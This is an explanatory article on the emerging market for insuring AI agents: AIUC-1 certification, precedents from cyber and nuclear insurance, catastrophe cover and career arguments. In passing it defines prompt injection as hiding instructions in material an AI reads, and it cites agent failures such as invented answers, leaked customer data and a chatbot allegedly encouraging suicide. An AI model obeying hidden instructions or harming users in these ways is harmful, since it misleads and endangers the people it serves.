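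ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for jobs such as customer support, was the first company to insure such agents with a policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, based on real failures such as invented answers and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the AI reads. The company earned the certificate, and insurers could use the test results to judge the risk. ElevenLabs (2026) announced on February 11 that its policy was live. The policy can cover losses caused by an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

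ElevenLabs didn't report how many tests its agents failed or what it fixed as a result. It did describe a customer whose agent, which answers questions about property, earned its own certificate in four weeks. ElevenLabs says the process made that agent safer and more secure. This is some evidence that certification changes products, but it comes from a company that sells those products.

Much about the insurance isn't public either. In an article about Lovable, a platform for building software with AI, Stan reported that cover for users of certified agents comes through Lloyd's. Separate syndicates at Lloyd's fund claims, but neither Stan nor ElevenLabs named the ones involved or gave a policy limit. AIUC doesn't appear to have announced a paid claim. A buyer can't tell from the certificate how much the policy would pay or which failures it excludes.

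### Can AIUC judge its own customers?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which helped inflate the ratings. He also notes that AIUC's customers choose their own auditor and decide which agent to certify.

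The founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it would lose money if agents it certified caused losses. Their argument is weaker if Lloyd's syndicates pay the claims. AIUC would gain from each new certificate right away, but might lose commission or its backers only after several bad years. It may have agreed to share the losses, but those terms aren't public. The syndicates have a stronger reason to be strict, though they may depend on AIUC's tests to judge the risk.

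AIUC acknowledges some of these problems. It told the Financial Stability Board that it had a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warned that relying on only a few assurance providers could give many institutions the same false confidence. It also said that a supplier's certificate doesn't prove that a bank has set up the product safely. A certified agent could still do a lot of damage if the bank gave it access to the wrong payment system.

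Adam Shostack, a security trainer, predicts in *AI Insurance Won't Save You* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that no customer will ever receive a payout from AI insurance. He argues that cyber insurers ask vague questions, don't check the answers until a customer makes a claim, and then use any errors to refuse it. He expects AI insurers to do the same, though he says he isn't criticising any particular firm.

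AIUC addresses part of this by testing agents before they get cover. But agents change between tests, and AIUC says that a new model, new instructions or wider permissions may call for a fresh assessment. If a company changed its model in May and the agent caused a loss in June, the insurer might argue that it had never agreed to cover that version. The policy wording and a record of paid claims would both matter a great deal here, but neither is public.

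### The market in late 2026

General insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. By November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies. Atrium, an insurer at Lloyd's, says that AI exclusions are becoming more common, including ones based on wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policy language. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the US government should help develop a market for AI insurance.

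Exclusions help startups because a company whose policy excludes AI knows it isn't covered, when it might otherwise hope the policy would pay. Industry experts told Flo and Rudolf in 2024 that exclusions were coming.

AIUC has several competitors, and some publish more about their policies. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation. Testudo, which insures businesses that use generative AI, offers up to $9.25 million, backed by Apollo, Atrium and QBE. *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026) describes how Daniel Elechiguerra and three Stanford classmates are building Harbor, a newer competitor.

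These policies are best suited to ordinary business mistakes. Goldman's examples include an AI sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that misstates tax information. Such mistakes have an identifiable victim and a loss that an insurer can estimate. Damage to a company's reputation is much harder to insure, as Flo and Rudolf's customers pointed out.

Injuries are harder to predict. OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives. Testudo's chief executive told S&P Global that many insurers don't realise they could be exposed to claims like these. This market mostly doesn't cover very large losses. Armilla's limit is $25 million, one-twentieth of the $500 million in damage that California's SB 1047 would have counted as a disaster.

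Insurers also have little data for setting prices. The 173 lawsuits that Trout and colleagues counted don't show how often AI systems fail. If 50 agents leaked customer data last year, an insurer would need to know what each leak cost and whether companies were using 5,000 agents or 5 million.

Tests can't fully replace this information. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests could show how its agents respond when someone tries to make them fail, but not how often they fail in normal use or how much those failures cost. Flo and Rudolf tried to get around the same problem by using claims data for human lawyers. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage financial companies to adopt a common way of classifying AI incidents and near misses that covers what failed, who was harmed and what limited the loss. That would help insurers set prices, especially if companies also reported how many agents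 they used.

Kvist nevertheless predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. That is at least five times the whole professional indemnity market, by Flo and Rudolf's estimate. The policies on sale in 2026 make up a far smaller market.

### What differed between the teams

AIUC's founders had the insurance experience that Flo and Rudolf lacked, and an investor who was already looking for a company like theirs. Their first product, a certificate, was also easier to launch. It can help a company reassure its customers even before an insurer agrees to cover the company, whereas Flo and Rudolf had nothing to sell without a reinsurer.

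AIUC probably benefited from better timing too. Many of the companies Flo and Rudolf interviewed in 2024 still had a person checking the AI's work, so they could rely on their existing insurance. By 2026 companies were using agents that acted with less supervision, and insurers were adding exclusions. With only two teams to compare, it's hard to tell how much each difference mattered. Flo and Rudolf advised other founders to involve an industry expert very early and probably to make their first hire someone with strong insurance connections.

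AIUC's funding and customers show that there is demand for its product, but not that the product makes AI safer. Better evidence of safety would be certified agents causing fewer losses than similar uncertified ones, or companies fixing faults they would otherwise have left alone.

AIUC wants to insure much more than voice and coding agents. Kvist said in the Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For* that he works on underwriting frontier AI systems, and he and Dattani discussed their plans in Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. But neither ElevenLabs nor Lovable is a frontier lab, and AIUC has not yet shown that it can sell insurance to the companies Flo and Rudolf ruled out.

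## Whether insurers would make advanced AI safer

The case for this career as safety work depends on whether insurers would change what AI companies do before accidents happen. If insurers only pay claims afterward, the people who price policies, write standards or draft insurance laws help victims and businesses but do little about AI risk. Scholars have looked to two older markets, cyber and nuclear insurance, for evidence and have reached different conclusions.

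### The warning from cyber insurance

Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data breaches, have spent more than two decades trying to make their customers more secure. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that they have mostly failed and that insurers would probably do worse with AI.

One problem was a lack of data. For years, US companies generally had to report only breaches of personal data. They kept quiet about most other attacks to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, so insurers couldn't tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers eventually built up their own claims records, but attackers kept changing tactics. A surge of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, took insurers by surprise in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.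 AI incidents can be just as hard to see. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a company's software, neither the company nor its insurer may ever learn that AI played a part.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, in which they might ask whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Closer inspection annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding competitor. So insurers set most premiums by revenue and industry. If a company paying $200,000 a year for cover spent $500,000 on better security, its premium would stay the same, and much of the benefit would go to its insurer.

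Insurers also didn't know which safeguards to demand. They often supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation after an attack, and the lawyer may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, because a plaintiff could use the record. Leaving this out helps the customer in court but deprives insurers of evidence they need to learn which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to similarly pay for lawyers and symbolic safeguards that reduce lawsuits without reducing harm.

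An attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud could hit many customers at once, so cyber insurers limit how much they cover. AI also depends on a small number of suppliers. If insurers won't sell large policies, some companies may ignore the largest risks.

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for some AI risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are public and may become frequent enough for insurers to price well. For most other systems, they would rather have governments require incident reports, as California's SB 53 does. They accept that regulators would also struggle to choose the right safeguards, so they mainly argue for collecting data first.

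Cristian Trout reads the record of cyber insurance more favourably. In 2017, the year of the very large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4% of their premiums. Trout blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 on the sudden shift to working from home during the pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the ransomware surge from 2019, so the pandemic can't explain all of it. Insurers can also make a profit without making anyone safer. Trout accepts that the overall figures are weak evidence of how well insurers judge individual customers.

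### When insurance reduces harm

Trout agrees that regulation by insurance often fails, and has tried to work out when it succeeds. He works for AIUC, but GovAI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded this research.

His model starts with the care a company would take if liability worked perfectly. Real companies usually take less because of competition, overconfidence and other distortions. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, but increases it through the insurer's prices, conditions and inspections. It reduces harm only if the increase is larger.

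Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on preventing catastrophes, but competition leads it to spend $40 million. Once insured, it would choose to spend only $30 million. If the insurer's conditions add $30 million, spending rises to $60 million and insurance has helped. If they add only $5 million, spending falls to $35 million, and the public is less safe than if the developer had no insurance.

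It follows that insurers can't improve on a company that already takes the right amount of care. Trout finds several reasons to think frontier developers don't, at least where catastrophes are concerned:

- **They are racing for customers.** A developer that stops its model inventing facts will win business. One that prevents a rare disaster may gain nothing its customers can see. Trout cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority.
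- **They share a reputation.** Trout's worry that each developer will leave prevention to the others has a precedent in nuclear power, where the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt every US operator.
- **Good intentions aren't enough.** If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one will release it.
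- **Their founders tend to be optimists.** Venture capital rewards people who take large risks, and no developer has enough experience of disasters to correct its judgement.

To his surprise, Trout didn't find that the main problem was developers being judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they would owe). He estimated in 2025 that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Google or Microsoft could pay that themselves, although several startups couldn't, and the largest startups have grown a great deal since. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. If he's right, guaranteeing payment wouldn't make AI much safer. An insurer would also have to demand precautions or fund research that no single developer wants to pay for.

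Trout thinks insurers are most likely to make an industry safer when they specialise in it and sell a few very large policies. People in the insurance business told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Clear, strict liability also helps, because it leaves lawyers less to argue about. So does having one insurer cover the whole industry, because no competitor can then copy its safety research. But under negligence, courts tend to compare a company with its peers, so an insurer with a monopoly could save money by keeping everyone's standards low.

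Studies of pollution insurance give his theory some support. Insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to reduce them, but insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to do little good and sometimes makes firms less careful. Engineers understand storage tanks much better than frontier AI, though, so an AI insurer would have a harder time knowing which precautions to require.

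### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is Trout's best example. US utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act channels liability to the plant's operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. It also requires the operator to carry insurance.

A pool of private insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, pays roughly the first $500 million of claims from a nuclear accident. All US operators then share the next $13 billion or so, which they pay only after an accident. The Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for anything more. Under the same arrangement, insurers would pay about $500 million of a $30 billion AI disaster and the industry would pay about $13 billion. Taxpayers or the victims would bear the remaining $16.5 billion or so.

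The insurers seem to have judged the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A 1975 government report had put the rate at one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' rate means an accident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years. Trout cites a 1992 review of accident data that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

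This evidence is weaker than it looks. Insurers charge extra when they are unsure, so their premiums probably implied a higher risk than they believed. The US has had roughly 100 reactors for most of the time since 1979 and no further core meltdowns, so the insurers' figure was far too high for that period, perhaps because plants became safer.

Insurers can also price a risk well without preventing it. Three Mile Island had liability insurance when it melted down. Afterwards, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). A company must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect its premium. Serious incidents became much rarer. INPO had power over operators partly because the federal regulator could take away their licences. INPO once forced out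 two of a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to that regulator. No US agency has similar power over frontier AI developers.

Congress required nuclear plant operators to share one another's losses in 1975, but they didn't police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying a mutual insurer in advance. This casts doubt on the idea that AI developers would watch one another if they had to share the cost of a catastrophe, because a payment due only after the disaster may be too easy to ignore.

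The comparison with AI has other problems. NEIL covers its members' own losses, such as a wrecked reactor, but an AI mutual would mainly cover harm to other people. Trout expects moral hazard to be worse for that kind of coverage. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. A criminal can also misuse an AI model from anywhere in the world, and Trout concedes that insurers have trouble reducing deliberate harm.

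Tran (2026) adds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI harms often cross borders. A company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on an American model that anyone can download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the law may be fairly clear about the local company's liability but not the American developer's. Nuclear law avoids that question by specifying in advance that the operator is liable. Tran also asks why the public should underwrite a private technology that may not produce a public good comparable to vaccination or clean energy.

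### Small accidents and catastrophes

Trout's analysis complicates the case for working at an AI insurer. He sees the most room for improvement in catastrophes that harm third parties, which insurers avoid. Today's startups mostly insure small accidents that harm customers, where he sees the least. Existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

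Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover a frontier developer for a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. He expects the market to fail above $500 million. At 8%, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year, enough to pay for a total loss every 12 or 13 years. Insurers probably don't expect disasters that often, and the price mainly reflects how little they know about the risk.

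Trout and colleagues hope that insuring ordinary AI losses will help insurers develop and test ways to insure catastrophic ones, since both need incident records, tests, audits and standards. This is plausible, but there are only a handful of frontier developers to insure, and an insurer wouldn't learn much about the chance of a pandemic from a thousand claims over wrong refunds. Someone who joins a startup to reduce catastrophic risk is betting that its work will extend from ordinary losses to catastrophic ones. Testing for dangerous capabilities or having a frontier developer as a customer would be good signs.

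### Ways to cover catastrophes

Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate that would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would have to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and infrastructure failures. Developers couldn't use insurers they own (captives), and the insurer would need a high credit rating. He thinks a broad mandate for $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the worst risks and the largest companies would insure themselves.

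Since insurers probably wouldn't offer $2 billion in coverage voluntarily, he would encourage developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a pool like the nuclear one, and this pool would charge more than a mutual. A mutual could borrow its members' engineers and return any surplus to the members. But Flo and Rudolf found in 2024 that frontier labs had better uses for their money, so a mutual may depend on the mandate.

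A government backstop can cover larger losses than either. Trout and colleagues say that in return, the government could charge premiums, set security requirements and share summary results from its classified tests of AI models. Much depends on how the backstop is designed. Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest surplus. But the terrorism backstop Congress created after the September 11 attacks is a subsidy, and there is evidence that it has made insurers less careful. Allen wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI and introduce it in stages.

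Catastrophe bonds, which Reti and Weil favour, are expensive because investors must put up the whole sum in advance. They supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would also know much less about a developer's models than the developer does, so someone would still have to test and audit those models.

According to the broadest plan, published by GovAI in July 2026, cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the whole industry cooperates. That target is for businesses that build or use AI agents. For catastrophes caused by frontier AI, the plan relies instead on the remedies above. Its co-authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. Rosanes calls it an AIUC study in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, and four of the co-authors work at AIUC.

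Much of the plan is meant to fix what went wrong in cyber insurance. Insurers would pool their incident data, replace questionnaires with repeated technical tests, and require a proper investigation before settling a major claim. The most encouraging precedent is anaesthesia, where insurers and a doctors' association pooled confidential malpractice claims and used them to write safer procedures. Doctors who followed these paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although better equipment and drugs probably contributed. Trout and colleagues admit that insurers don't normally share data, because each hopes to profit from knowing more than its competitors.

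### Arguments for and against the career

Few people have published an explicit assessment of AI insurance as a career. Flo and Rudolf's account of why they gave up is one of the closest. Most of the arguments below come from people writing about policy, and applying them to careers is an inference.

**Few people have the right skills.** Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers have staff who can audit an AI system, and Trout says nearly all the relevant expertise is inside AI companies. A newcomer who understands both insurance and AI could have an unusual amount of influence. General AI auditing is more crowded. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the UK alone has more than 500 firms offering AI assurance, though few if any are officially accredited.

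**Customers can pay for the work.** In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Safety work funded by customers doesn't have to compete for grants. But customers may prefer a certificate that is easy to get over a strict one, as they did in cyber insurance.

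**Private standards can move faster than laws, and sometimes become law.** Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with electrical fires, and governments later wrote its standards into regulations. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Someone who writes a good AI standard now might influence future regulation.

**Insurance adapts slowly.** Cyber insurers are still experimenting with policy wording after several decades, and the nuclear industry built its best institutions only after an accident. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. Insurers might keep up by basing prices on test results, but none has yet shown that this works for frontier AI.

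**Insurance could speed up AI.** Many supporters of insurance see this as a benefit. Allen describes it as both speeding up new technology and regulating its safety. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. Insurance would reassure some of them, and their spending would help pay for the next generation of models. People who think AI is already advancing too fast should see this speedup as a drawback, unless insurers' safeguards make up for it.

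**Nobody can insure against extinction.** Trout and colleagues accept this but suggest, as Weil does, that covering smaller disasters could also reduce the largest risks. Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' products.

**The same person might do more good elsewhere.** If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, a lawyer could achieve more by working on compulsory incident reporting, which would also give insurers the data they lack. Trout acknowledges that effective private regulation could stop governments from developing their own expertise. Trout also expects a specialised insurer to fund work on testing for dangerous capabilities and on controlling AI systems that people can't trust, but technical researchers can already do this work without one.
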